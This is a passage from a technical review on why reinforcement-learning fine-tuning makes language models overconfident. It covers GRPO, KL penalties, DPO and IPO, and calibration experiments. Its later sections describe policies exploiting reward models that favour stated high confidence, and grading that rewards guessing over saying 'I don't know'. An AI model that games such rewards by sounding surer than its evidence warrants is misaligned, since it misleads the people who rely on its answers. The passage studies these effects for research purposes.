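| 0.99 | 540 | 5,400 |
| 0.999 | 5,100 | 51,000 |

Xie and colleagues write that slightly better tokens receive "exponentially more probability mass", but in this derivation the policy approaches certainty much more slowly. The remaining probability of B shrinks roughly as 1/(ηΔt), so each further tenfold reduction takes about ten times as long. The odds do grow exponentially under the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each step to cancel the factor π(1 − π). Both methods reach certainty in the limit, but a finite run may leave the probabilities of answers with nearly equal rewards close to where they started.

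PPO and GRPO also limit how far one update can raise a probability, often to about 20%. This does little to prevent concentration, because four increases of 20% can raise a probability from 0.5 to 1. Training runs can get close to certainty fairly quickly. Ma and colleagues report an average confidence above 0.98 after about 120 steps of GRPO training.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive similar equations for GRPO to study how a faulty checker, which sometimes accepts wrong responses and rejects right ones, affects training. The outcome depends on the rate at which the checker accepts right responses minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If the difference is positive, the policy ends up always giving right responses, and noise in the checker only slows it down. The probability of a wrong response falls as 1/t² with a perfect checker and as 1/t with one that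 sometimes rejects right responses. In their tests on Python problems with artificial noise, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose when the difference was positive and fell when it was negative.

Rad and colleagues see this as good news because a noisy checker need not lower the final accuracy. The same equations describe the two-answer example, in which the checker accepts A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. If A is always correct and the checker is noisy, developers want the policy to become certain of A. If the checker is perfect but A is correct on only 60% of questions, the policy receives the same rewards and becomes just as certain, which makes it overconfident by 40 percentage points.

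### Which of several equal responses wins

When responses tie, the reward does not determine where training ends, and the theoretical accounts disagree. Lochab and colleagues derive winner-takes-all behaviour for GRPO. For two correct responses with probabilities π₁ and π₂, the expected change in log(π₁/π₂) at each update is

η A⁺ K (π₁ − π₂),

where A⁺ is the advantage of a correct response and K is the number of samples. In a group of eight samples, a response with probability 0.4 appears 3.2 times on average and one with probability 0.1 appears 0.8 times. Every appearance brings an equal push upwards, so the commoner response pulls ahead and appears more often still. A response with a probability of 1% has only an 8% chance of appearing in the group at all.

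They confirmed this with a small artificial policy that had three correct outputs. It converged on whichever correct output was most probable at the start. When the outputs started out equally probable, chance differences in the first samples determined which one it converged on. Rad and colleagues also found that the initially most probable correct response comes to dominate under GRPO.

*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) concludes instead that GRPO on average preserves the ratios between correct responses, and that diversity disappears only because random sampling makes those ratios drift. It predicts winner-takes-all behaviour for STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct responses. *RL's Razor* (2025) argues that, with a right-or-wrong reward and under certain regularity conditions, policy gradient converges to the optimal policy closest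 in KL divergence to the starting one. If the model can represent every distribution, this policy removes the wrong responses and keeps the right ones in their original proportions.

The two accounts disagree because they model updates differently. Lochab and colleagues give every response its own adjustable score and follow the ordinary gradient, which raises a correct response's score in proportion to its current probability. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar let every correct response's probability grow at the same percentage rate, so the ratios between these probabilities stay fixed. A real language model does neither exactly, because its responses share weights and an update to one changes many others. We therefore can't determine from theory alone whether two answers with a 45% chance each would stay evenly mixed or one would displace the other.

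A limited model may also have to choose between diversity and accuracy. Dymetman gives an example with three right and two wrong responses. One candidate policy roughly keeps the base model's proportions among the right responses and is right 93% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single response and is right 98% of the time. If the model can represent only these two policies, reward maximisation selects the second, even though a diverse policy with perfect accuracy exists in principle.

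However, a policy can concentrate while moving away from the highest reward. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove that, under assumptions about step size and response length, GRPO and two related algorithms concentrate the policy on a single solution strategy with high probability. In their experiments on Qwen and Phi models, accuracy rose and later dropped abruptly under five training recipes. A policy that stayed certain of its answers as its accuracy fell would be more overconfident than the five-premise argument predicts.

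### Falling entropy during RLVR

Many researchers have observed that entropy falls during RLVR, as the argument predicts. Jin and colleagues tested what drives the fall by changing one part of GRPO at a time. Before training, their model had an entropy of about 0.37 per token and an average accuracy of 20.4% on five mathematics benchmarks. The table shows some of the versions they trained.

| Training | Final entropy | Average accuracy |
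|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| GRPO with a higher limit on probability increases | 0.539 | 44.0% |
| GRPO with a bonus that holds entropy near its initial level | 0.309 | 45.4% |
| No updates from tokens with negative advantage | 0.015 | 42.3% |
| No updates from tokens with positive advantage | 0.884 | 42.7% |

The results support part of Xie and colleagues' argument, because positive advantages cause the concentration of probability. Most sampled tokens were already probable, and a positive advantage makes them more probable. A negative advantage takes probability from them and spreads it over tokens the model did not sample.

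But the table is also evidence against the premise that training for reward always ends near a corner. When the limit on probability increases was raised from 20% to 28%, with the reward unchanged, entropy ended above its initial level and accuracy more than doubled. The higher limit lets improbable tokens with positive advantages gain more probability in each update. Over a run of practical length, an algorithm setting can matter more than the location of the theoretical optimum.

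Jin and colleagues also linked entropy to confidence. After GRPO, the average log-probability per token was higher for both right and wrong responses, and the gap between them had narrowed. Both changes were larger when the researchers rewarded low entropy and smaller when they rewarded high entropy. Because they varied entropy directly, this is better evidence than a correlation. However, log-probability per token does not measure overconfidence, because it cannot be compared with accuracy, and a model whose accuracy has doubled should also be more confident. The narrower gap is more worrying, because the model's probabilities now separate right responses from wrong ones less well.

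Entropy can also rise under a correctness-only reward. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) derives the condition from the identity

dH/dt = −Cov(log π, d log π/dt),

where H is the entropy. Entropy falls when the responses that gain are mostly those that were already probable, and rises when they are mostly improbable ones. In the two-answer example, suppose the policy starts by giving B 90% and A 10%, although A is right more often. As training moves probability to A, entropy first rises from 0.33 to 0.69, at even odds, and only then falls towards zero.

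A fall in entropy can also come from the removal of errors. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, split a policy's entropy over whole responses into three parts:

H = H(right or wrong) + p₊ H(responses, given right) + p₋ H(responses, given wrong),

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of a right and a wrong response. Total entropy can fall because the policy has stopped making varied mistakes, because it has become more consistently right or wrong, or because it has lost some of its correct solutions. Only the loss of correct solutions is the collapse that worries researchers who study diversity.

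Average entropy per token, the figure that training software usually reports, is a weighted average over right and wrong responses. If entropy is 0.2 for right responses and 0.5 for wrong ones, a rise in accuracy from 40% to 80% lowers the average from 0.38 to 0.26, even though the entropy of each kind is unchanged. Yu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with six RLVR algorithms, and wrong responses did have higher token entropy than right ones in all twelve final models.

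The comparison also shows that entropy is a poor guide to accuracy. The GTPO algorithm drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet the larger model solved 71% of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics benchmark. The best of the six algorithms reached 77%. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between algorithms mean little. Entropy can be near zero whether accuracy is 71% or 20%, so an entropy curve can't show overconfidence unless accuracy is also measured.

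### Confidence read in other ways

The argument is about how likely the policy is to give an answer, so it also applies to sample agreement. It applies to self-evaluation only if training also rewards the model for judging answers correctly. In that case, the probability of "yes" should jump from 0 to 1 where an answer's chance of being right passes 50%. Xie and colleagues saw a similar pattern in several open models, whose confidence was near zero where accuracy was low and rose sharply to nearly one past a threshold. They did not compare these models with versions from before reward training, so the pattern is consistent with the theory but does not show that reward training caused it.

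The argument does not apply to stated confidence, because a correctness-only reward gives the same score to "A, and I'm 60% sure" and "A, and I'm 99% sure". A policy that always answers A could state either number, or mix the two in any proportion, and still be optimal. If stated confidence becomes too high under such a reward, the cause must be something other than which policies are optimal, such as the model's initial tendencies or the side effects of updates meant to improve its answers.

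## What a KL penalty preserves and what it does not

The five-premise argument needs an average reward that is linear in the policy's probabilities. A KL penalty removes the linearity, because training then maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where y runs over the possible responses to a prompt, r(y) is the reward for each one and π_ref is the reference model. The best policy is

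π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z, and substitute it into the objective. The reference model cancels, leaving

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the only optimal policy, whereas many policies can tie for best without the penalty.

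In the three-answer example, the average rewards for A, B and C are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose the reference model is calibrated, so it gives the answers these same probabilities. With β = 1, the weights are 0.6e^0.6 = 1.09, 0.3e^0.3 = 0.40 and 0.1e^0.1 = 0.11, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.68, 0.25 and 0.07. The table shows how the best policy changes with β. KL divergence is in nats (natural-logarithm units).

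| β | A | B | C | Average confidence | Accuracy | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 46% | 46% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 53% | 49% | 0.015 |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 70% | 54% | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.975 | 0.024 | 0.001 | 95% | 59% | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% | 60% | 0.51 |

The policy is overconfident by 4 percentage points at β = 1 and by 36 at β = 0.1. A larger β reduces the overconfidence, but no finite value removes it here. Only the ratio r/β matters, so a value of β means little unless we also know the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

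The last column shows why the penalty is weak in this example. The reference model already gives A a probability of 0.6, so moving all the probability to A produces a KL divergence of only −log 0.6 = 0.51 nats. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.051, while the average reward rises by 0.14. The penalty is much larger for moving to an answer to which the reference model gives a low probability.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) points out that under a KL penalty, every answer with nonzero probability in the reference model also has nonzero probability in the best policy. This is true at any positive β, but the probability can be negligible. At β = 0.01, B's probability is about 5 in 100 trillion.

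### The reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood of new evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. In their example, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the best policy is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditional on the text being inoffensive.

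Whether the posterior is calibrated depends on whether r/β is the correct log-likelihood, up to a constant. Suppose the model reads a document that would appear with probability 0.2 if A were right, 0.8 if B were, and 0.4 if C were. If r/β is the logarithm of these numbers, the best policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%, which are the correct posterior probabilities. If a developer halves β without changing the reward, the probabilities become 10%, 83% and 7%, the same as if the model had read two independent documents that each gave this evidence.

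A reward that only rules out answers also preserves calibration. Suppose the model can recognise that C is impossible, and C earns an extremely low reward while A and B earn equal rewards. The best policy then removes C and rescales A and B to 67% and 33%, which are their true chances given that C is wrong.

A correctness-only reward adds no new evidence when the model can't tell the questions apart. Its average for A is 0.6 because A is right 60% of the time, which the calibrated reference model already reflects. The best policy still uses the model's own estimate as if it were new evidence, and so becomes more confident. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β. This is a serious gap for calibration, because the wrong β makes even a good reward count as stronger evidence than it is.

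Two special cases show how precise the reward has to be. Let p(y) be the true chance that answer y is right. If

r(y) = β log(p(y)/π_ref(y)),

the reference model cancels and the best policy is exactly p, for any β. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, use a log-ratio reward of this kind to give penalised training an exact target. A developer who wanted a calibrated policy this way would have to know p already. And if the reference model is itself equal to p, this reward is zero for every answer.

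Now suppose instead that r(y) = log p(y) and the reference model equals p. The best policy is then proportional to

p(y) · p(y)^(1/β) = p(y)^(1 + 1/β).

Raising probabilities to the power 1/T and normalising them is the same as sampling at temperature T, so this policy is p at temperature β/(1 + β). This temperature is always below 1, which makes the policy sharper than p. With β = 1 the temperature is 0.5, and the three answers get 78%, 20% and 2%. With β = 10 it is 0.91, and they get 62%, 29% and 9%. Because only the temperature has changed, a single rescaling of the log-probabilities can undo the sharpening.

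This reward gives each answer a fixed number, whatever probability the policy assigns to that answer, so the average reward is still linear in the policy's probabilities and favours A. The reward is therefore not a proper scoring rule, although it looks like the logarithmic score.

### How far a given KL divergence lets probabilities move

Developers often monitor the KL divergence from the reference model during training. Pinsker's inequality turns it into a limit on how far probabilities have moved: no answer's probability can differ between the two models by more than

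√(KL/2).

At 0.02 nats the limit is 0.1, or 10 percentage points. The limit can be close to the real change. In the three-answer example with β = 1, the KL divergence of 0.015 nats allows a move of 8.6 points, and A's probability rises by 8 points. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, which any two distributions satisfy, and at 5 nats the formula gives 158. At a divergence of several nats, the limit therefore guarantees nothing about any answer's probability.

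A large KL divergence from the reference model doesn't show that the answers have changed much. Developers measure the divergence over whole responses, and the divergence over final answers can't be larger than that. A policy that has learned to write in a different style may be many nats from the reference model and still give answers A, B and C the same probabilities as before.

The reported figure is also usually an average over prompts. If training collapsed the policy completely onto A for 4% of prompts and changed nothing elsewhere, the average would be 0.04 × 0.51 = 0.02 nats. Pinsker's inequality still holds on average, so 0.02 nats can raise average confidence in a fixed set of answers by at most 10 points, but the change on individual prompts can be much larger.

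ECE can rise sharply even when the divergence is small. Suppose a model gives 50% confidence to every answer in a set and half of them are right, so its ECE is 0. Training then raises its confidence to 51% on the right answers and lowers it to 49% on the wrong ones. Each change produces a divergence of 0.0002 nats. If the bins separate 49% from 51%, one bin has an accuracy of 100% and the other an accuracy of 0%. ECE jumps to 0.49 because of how it groups answers, even though the model is no more overconfident on average and its confidence now separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

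### When the best policy is itself collapsed

Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving the diversity of the original model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that this depends on the settings. Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z and gives

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = (π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

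In the policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward, the ratio between two responses' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues take two responses that are equally likely under the reference model and differ in reward by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, the higher-reward response is more than 10^43 times as likely as the other under the optimal policy. Optimising this objective perfectly would therefore collapse the policy, so a better algorithm wouldn't prevent the collapse.

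Huang and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for strategies, their term for groups of responses that training reinforces together. When the reward gap between the best and second-best strategies is large enough relative to β, the optimal distribution puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy. In the three-answer example, the gap is 0.3, and A gets more than 99% of the probability when β is below about 0.076.

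The same formula shows when a faulty reward reverses a reference model's correct ranking. Suppose answer A is twice as likely to be right as answer B, and the reference model correctly gives it twice the probability, but a reward model scores B higher by 0.1. The two answers are equally probable when 0.1 = β log 2, at β = 0.144. Above that value, A remains more probable. At β = 0.05, B is 3.7 times as probable as A. GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed such a reversal in a small simulation. They predicted that the preferred response would change at β = 0.132, and it changed between 0.15 and 0.10.

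If two responses earn the same reward, the exponential factor is 1, and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model at every β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a cause of collapse too. If the reference model strongly prefers one correct solution to another, the best policy does as well, and lowering β doesn't make the rarer solution more likely relative to the other. This doesn't harm calibration, because both solutions are correct.

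A correctness-only reward doesn't constrain the confidence a model states. With a KL penalty, however small, the best policy keeps the reference model's mix of stated confidences for each answer, but not its probability of giving that answer. For example, if the reference model output "60%" whenever it answered A, so does the best policy, even when its probability of answering A has risen to 97.5%. In practice, stated confidences may still shift, because a real network shares weights between responses and training may stop before reaching the best policy.

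### Does the direction of the divergence matter?

KL divergence is not symmetric. The usual penalty is reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which averages over the policy's own responses. Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's responses. In the textbook view, minimising reverse KL concentrates a distribution on one peak of its target, while minimising forward KL spreads it over all of them.

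*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li et al., 2026) attributes the loss of diversity in GRPO to reverse KL. It treats reward maximisation as minimising reverse KL to a target proportional to exp(r/α), where α shrinks to zero, and argues that the reference penalty doesn't stop the collapse. But this target leaves the penalty out. When the penalty is included, the target is π*, which can be spread out or concentrated depending on β. Even without the penalty, the target spreads its probability evenly over responses that tie for the highest reward, so concentration on one of them has to come from the training process.

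GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the textbook view applies when the model is too simple to match its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A flexible model can match the whole target under either divergence. What changes the result is using forward KL as the penalty, because the best policy then has a different formula:

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-answer example with β = 0.1, Λ is 0.667 and the answers get 90%, 8% and 2%, compared with 97.5%, 2.4% and 0.1% under the usual penalty. The policy is now overconfident by 25 points instead of 36. Forward KL helps, but at β = 0.01 it still gives A 99%.

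Li and colleagues also tested a remedy on combinatorial problems, adding a term to GRPO that pulls the policy towards a spread-out target within each group of samples. On text problems, a score for solution quality rose from 40.1% to 43.9%. Since the added term is a squared error and also changes the target, the gain doesn't show that the direction of the divergence was the problem.

### Preferences that the policy exaggerates

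In RLHF, the reward usually comes from a Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that raters prefer one response to another is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two responses' rewards and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). If 60% of raters prefer A to B, an accurate reward model scores A higher than B by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

Suppose A and B are the only responses and the reference model is evenly split between them. The best policy's odds of A over B are then 1.5^(1/β). With β = 1, it gives A 60%, which matches the share of raters who prefer A. With β = 0.1, it gives A 98%, so the 40% who prefer B have almost no influence. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this outcome preference collapse and treats it as the extreme case of a bias that comes from the KL penalty itself.

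Even with β set to 1, the policy generally won't match the raters' preferences, because it also depends on the reference model's. If the reference model gives A 80%, the odds are 4 × 1.5 = 6 and the policy gives A 86%. The paper proposes a different regulariser, designed to make the policy match the raters' preferences. In this example, an entropy bonus of strength 1 would do so, because the best policy is then proportional to e^r, which gives the 60–40 split.

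Preference collapse is miscalibration about what people prefer. It becomes miscalibration about facts only if the share of raters who favour an answer tracks its chance of being right. For example, if 60% of raters favour an answer that is certainly correct, a policy that always gives that answer is still calibrated about facts.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same best policy without training a reward model or sampling responses. As *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains, its central step is to write the reward in terms of policies, using the same rearrangement as in the derivation above. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the term β log Z cancels, and the loss is

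−log σ(β log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β log(π(l)/π_ref(l))).

This is a cross-entropy loss on the raters' choices, so it is a proper score for the preference probability that the policy implies, but not for the policy's own answer probabilities. If 60% of raters choose A, the loss is lowest when the implied preference for A is 60%. At a small β, this leads to the same exaggerated policy as RLHF.

A worse problem arises when every rater makes the same choice. The loss keeps falling as the difference between the two terms grows, so no finite difference minimises it at any β, and the penalty no longer keeps the policy near the reference model. A dataset with one judgement per pair looks unanimous even if raters would often disagree, so a model that can fit each pair separately will run into this problem. Stopping training early can limit how far the policy moves from the reference model.

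Azar and colleagues raised this objection and proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one. In the version that *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives, the loss is

(β log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β log(π(l)/π_ref(l)) − ½)²,

which is lowest at a finite difference even when raters are unanimous. The table shows the probability that each method's best policy gives to A, if A and B are the only responses and the reference model is evenly split.

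| Raters who prefer A | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 52% | 98% | 73% |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | over 99.9% | 98% |
| 100% | 100% | 62% | 100% | 99% |

IPO keeps the policy from reaching certainty, but the policy's probabilities don't match the raters' preferences either. The survey reports that DPO overfitted in a small artificial experiment and IPO did not.

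*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO also fails to keep the policy close to the reference model, because it controls only the ratio between the two responses in a pair. DPO's loss has the same limitation. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the data compare only A with B. A policy that gives them 2%, 1% and 97% has the same ratio of A to B, so it has the same loss as the reference model. Its KL divergence from the reference model is 2.1 nats, so a real KL penalty would increase its loss.

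### Experiments on β

The direct test would be to train one model at several values of β and measure calibration after each run. No such experiment seems to have been published. Existing studies mostly measure accuracy, benchmark scores or diversity.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) varied the KL penalty coefficient β in PPO training with two reward models. As β shrank, overall performance dropped sharply with a 13-billion-parameter reward model but held up better with a 70-billion-parameter one, which the paper attributes to larger reward models being harder to exploit. Scores on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges the responses, were highest at the lowest β, while scores on school mathematics fell. A weaker penalty moved the policy towards responses its reward model scored highly, at the expense of other abilities. It could also make the policy more confident if the reward model gives confident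 answers higher scores, but the experiment didn't measure confidence.

The effect of β also depends on how the training code implements the penalty. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics with β between 0.05 and 1. The simplest estimate of the KL divergence from sampled responses is log(π/π_ref). Subtracting this estimate from the reward gives the correct gradient on average, and training was stable. Adding it to the loss instead gives a gradient that averages to zero, so the penalty has no systematic effect at any β. Several of these runs became unstable.

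GRPO usually puts a different KL estimate in the loss. Shah and colleagues found this version stable, but its gradient is biased, so it doesn't optimise the intended objective. GX-Chen and colleagues note that it may amount to a forward KL penalty. The formula for π* is therefore only a rough guide to the policy that a GRPO run with a KL penalty should reach.

Experiments on diversity agree better with the theory. In GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the policy collapsed onto the highest-reward action when β was small. With a large β, it covered more of the good actions but also gave more probability to bad ones. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied a small transformer that finds paths through a network of 100 points. Without a KL penalty, its paths kept becoming less varied even after every path on the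 training problems was valid. Adding the penalty preserved variety but sometimes lowered accuracy.

A penalty can also fail to preserve diversity. In *MaD-RL*, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) first taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve mathematics problems in five languages, using each about equally often. They then trained it with GRPO on a correctness-only reward, with a KL penalty of 0.04 towards that starting point. The model ended up writing mostly in Chinese on one set of problems and mostly in Spanish on another.

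If accuracy were the same in every language, the best policy would have kept the even split, but a small difference in accuracy is enough to make the split very uneven. At β = 0.04, if the model is 10 percentage points more accurate in one language than in the other four, the best policy gives that language e^2.5 ≈ 12 times the probability of each of the others, or 75% of the total. Chance early in training may also have contributed, since Kulkarni and colleagues stress that correctness-only training doesn't control which category becomes dominant. Huang and colleagues' runs ended in an abrupt loss of accuracy both with and without a KL penalty.

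None of these results can replace a measurement of calibration, because a loss of diversity is overconfidence only where the model is sometimes wrong. The path-finding model lost diversity after it had stopped making errors on the training problems, so it could not be overconfident on them. A model can also be overconfident without losing diversity. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60% has the same entropy as the calibrated policy, which gives them 60%, 30% and 10%, but it is right only 21% of the time with an average confidence of 46%.

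It is unclear how many current RLVR runs use a KL penalty. Shah and colleagues call KL regularisation "ubiquitous" in reinforcement learning for language models, but Ma and colleagues set the penalty to zero, and Huang and colleagues treat GRPO with a KL penalty as a separate method from plain GRPO.

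## Rewards that favour sounding sure

A correctness-only reward does not depend on stated confidence, but other rewards give higher scores to responses that sound surer. Suppose the reference model states 95% confidence in a tenth of its responses and 60% in the rest. If the reward is 0.1 higher for stating 95%, the best policy does so in 23% of its responses when the penalty weight β is 0.1, and in 94% when β is 0.02. With no penalty, it always states 95%. Its answers may be no more accurate than before. This overconfidence comes from an error in the score, so correcting the score removes it.

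### Reward models and stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether learned reward models have this flaw. They used prompts from RewardBench, each of which comes with a better and a worse response. To each prompt they added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10, and to each response they attached a confidence score. They tested a reward model for PPO training, based on Llama 3 8B, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, whose probabilities imply a reward.

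In one comparison, the two responses had the same text, but one copy carried a confidence rating from 7 to 10 and the other a rating from 0 to 3. Both scorers consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher. They did so both when the text was the better response to its prompt, where this preference is reasonable, and when it was the worse one. When the researchers put the low rating on the better response and the high rating on the worse one, the scorers favoured the worse response much more often than they had without ratings.

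The test doesn't show how much confidence each response deserved, because the worse response in a pair is not always wrong. The cause of the bias is also uncertain. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes it to human annotators, who often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and pass this preference on to the reward model. But preference data rarely include numerical confidence, so the scorers were probably trained on few lines like "Confidence: 2". They may instead have treated a low number as a sign of a poor response. Nobody seems to have published a similar test on the reward models of 2025 and 2026, so it is unclear how common the bias still is.

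### Training on a biased score and a corrected one

Leng and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with PPO, starting from versions that had been through SFT only. In the ordinary run, the prompts included no request for confidence. A second run used the same reward model but added the request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. Two further runs kept these prompts and changed the reward.

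One change, PPO-M, fine-tunes the reward model on copies of responses with high and low numbers attached. The model learns to score high confidence above low confidence for better responses, and the reverse for worse ones. The other change, PPO-C, leaves the reward model as it is. It removes the stated confidence s, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, from the response before scoring it. If the remaining text scores q and the running average of past scores is m, the reward is

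q + 2(q − m)(s − 0.5).

High confidence therefore raises the reward of a response that scores above average and lowers the reward of one that scores below average. The table shows results averaged over six question sets, which the models answered without step-by-step reasoning.

| Training | Llama ECE | Llama accuracy | Mistral ECE | Mistral accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.426 | 51.5% | 0.396 | 55.2% |
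| PPO, no requests for confidence | 0.411 | 54.1% | 0.401 | 55.7% |
| PPO, with requests for confidence | 0.459 | 53.8% | 0.411 | 55.4% |
| PPO-M | 0.375 | 54.4% | 0.327 | 55.7% |
| PPO-C | 0.334 | 53.6% | 0.353 | 55.1% |

Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, but on these averages it did so only for Mistral, and only slightly. Llama's expected calibration error fell on four of the six question sets, and its accuracy rose on those same four.

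The bias had a clearer effect on Llama once the training prompts asked for confidence, because the reward model then had numbers to score. On school mathematics and object counting, Llama's AUROC was exactly 0.5, and its ECE and accuracy added up to 1. A model that states full confidence on every question would produce these figures. Mistral's ECE rose by only 0.01 when the prompts asked for confidence.

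The best evidence that the reward itself matters comes from comparing this run with PPO-M, which used the same prompts and algorithm but a corrected reward model. ECE was 0.084 lower with PPO-M for both Llama and Mistral. The correction had little effect on conversation quality. Llama scored 8.05 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn chat, compared with 8.00 after ordinary PPO.

However, the corrections mostly lowered confidence without making it much better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Llama's average AUROC was 0.545 after ordinary PPO, 0.556 after PPO-M and 0.542 after PPO-C. On school mathematics, the PPO-M version solved only 12% of the problems and its ECE was still 0.84.

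One reason is that neither correction is a proper scoring rule. PPO-C's reward is linear in s, so the model maximises its expected reward by stating 100% when its response's expected score is even slightly above average, and 0% when it is slightly below. PPO-M trains the reward model only to compare high numbers with low ones, so it doesn't reward the policy for stating 60% in particular when its chance of being right is 60%.

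The same idea works with DPO. Leng and colleagues added the PPO-M comparisons to the DPO loss and continued training a Mistral model already trained with DPO. Its ECE on TruthfulQA fell from 0.291 to 0.104. Ordinary DPO on the same extra data lowered it to 0.212, so part of the improvement came from the data.

### Grading that gives nothing for "I don't know"

A score can also encourage unwarranted answers without any bias towards confident wording. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. An answer with probability p of being right earns on average

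p − (1 − p)L,

which is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold t, the grader sets L = t/(1 − t). Kalai and colleagues proposed writing this rule into the questions of existing benchmarks. The table shows the average score for answering.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Answer with a 30% chance of being right | Answer with an 80% chance of being right |
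|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 | +0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

When there is no penalty for wrong answers, any answer with a chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Someone who guesses 1,000 unknown birthdays at random gets about 2.7 right on average, while someone who abstains scores nothing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks, and nine of them marked each answer as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

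This explains why models answer when they should abstain, but only partly why they sound sure. If the grader gives "probably 7 March" the same mark as "7 March", a model can express doubt about its guess without losing marks. Hiding uncertainty improves the score only if the grader withholds credit from hedged answers.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument published in *Nature*, describes a scheme that gives 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t turns it into the penalty scheme. The two schemes favour the same behaviour when the model only maximises its score, but with a KL penalty they can lead to different policies unless the developer also adjusts β. At t = 90%, the penalty scheme's rewards are ten times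 as far apart as in the *Nature* scheme, which has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

Benchmark grading can influence a model even when it isn't the training reward, because developers use benchmark scores to choose data, algorithms and finished models. They may therefore reject a change that reduces errors but also lowers accuracy. Correctness-only RLVR uses the same grading as the training reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) reports that adding a moderate reward for "I don't know" to this kind of training can significantly reduce wrong answers.

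Kalai and colleagues tested the effect of grading on four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model 4,326 factual questions, then tried a simple method for reducing errors, in which the model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This produced fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt stated the credit for abstaining and the researchers graded accordingly, the method improved every model's score at every threshold above zero. At zero, where the prompt told the models never to abstain, the researchers had them choose the better of their two answers instead, and this also raised the scores.

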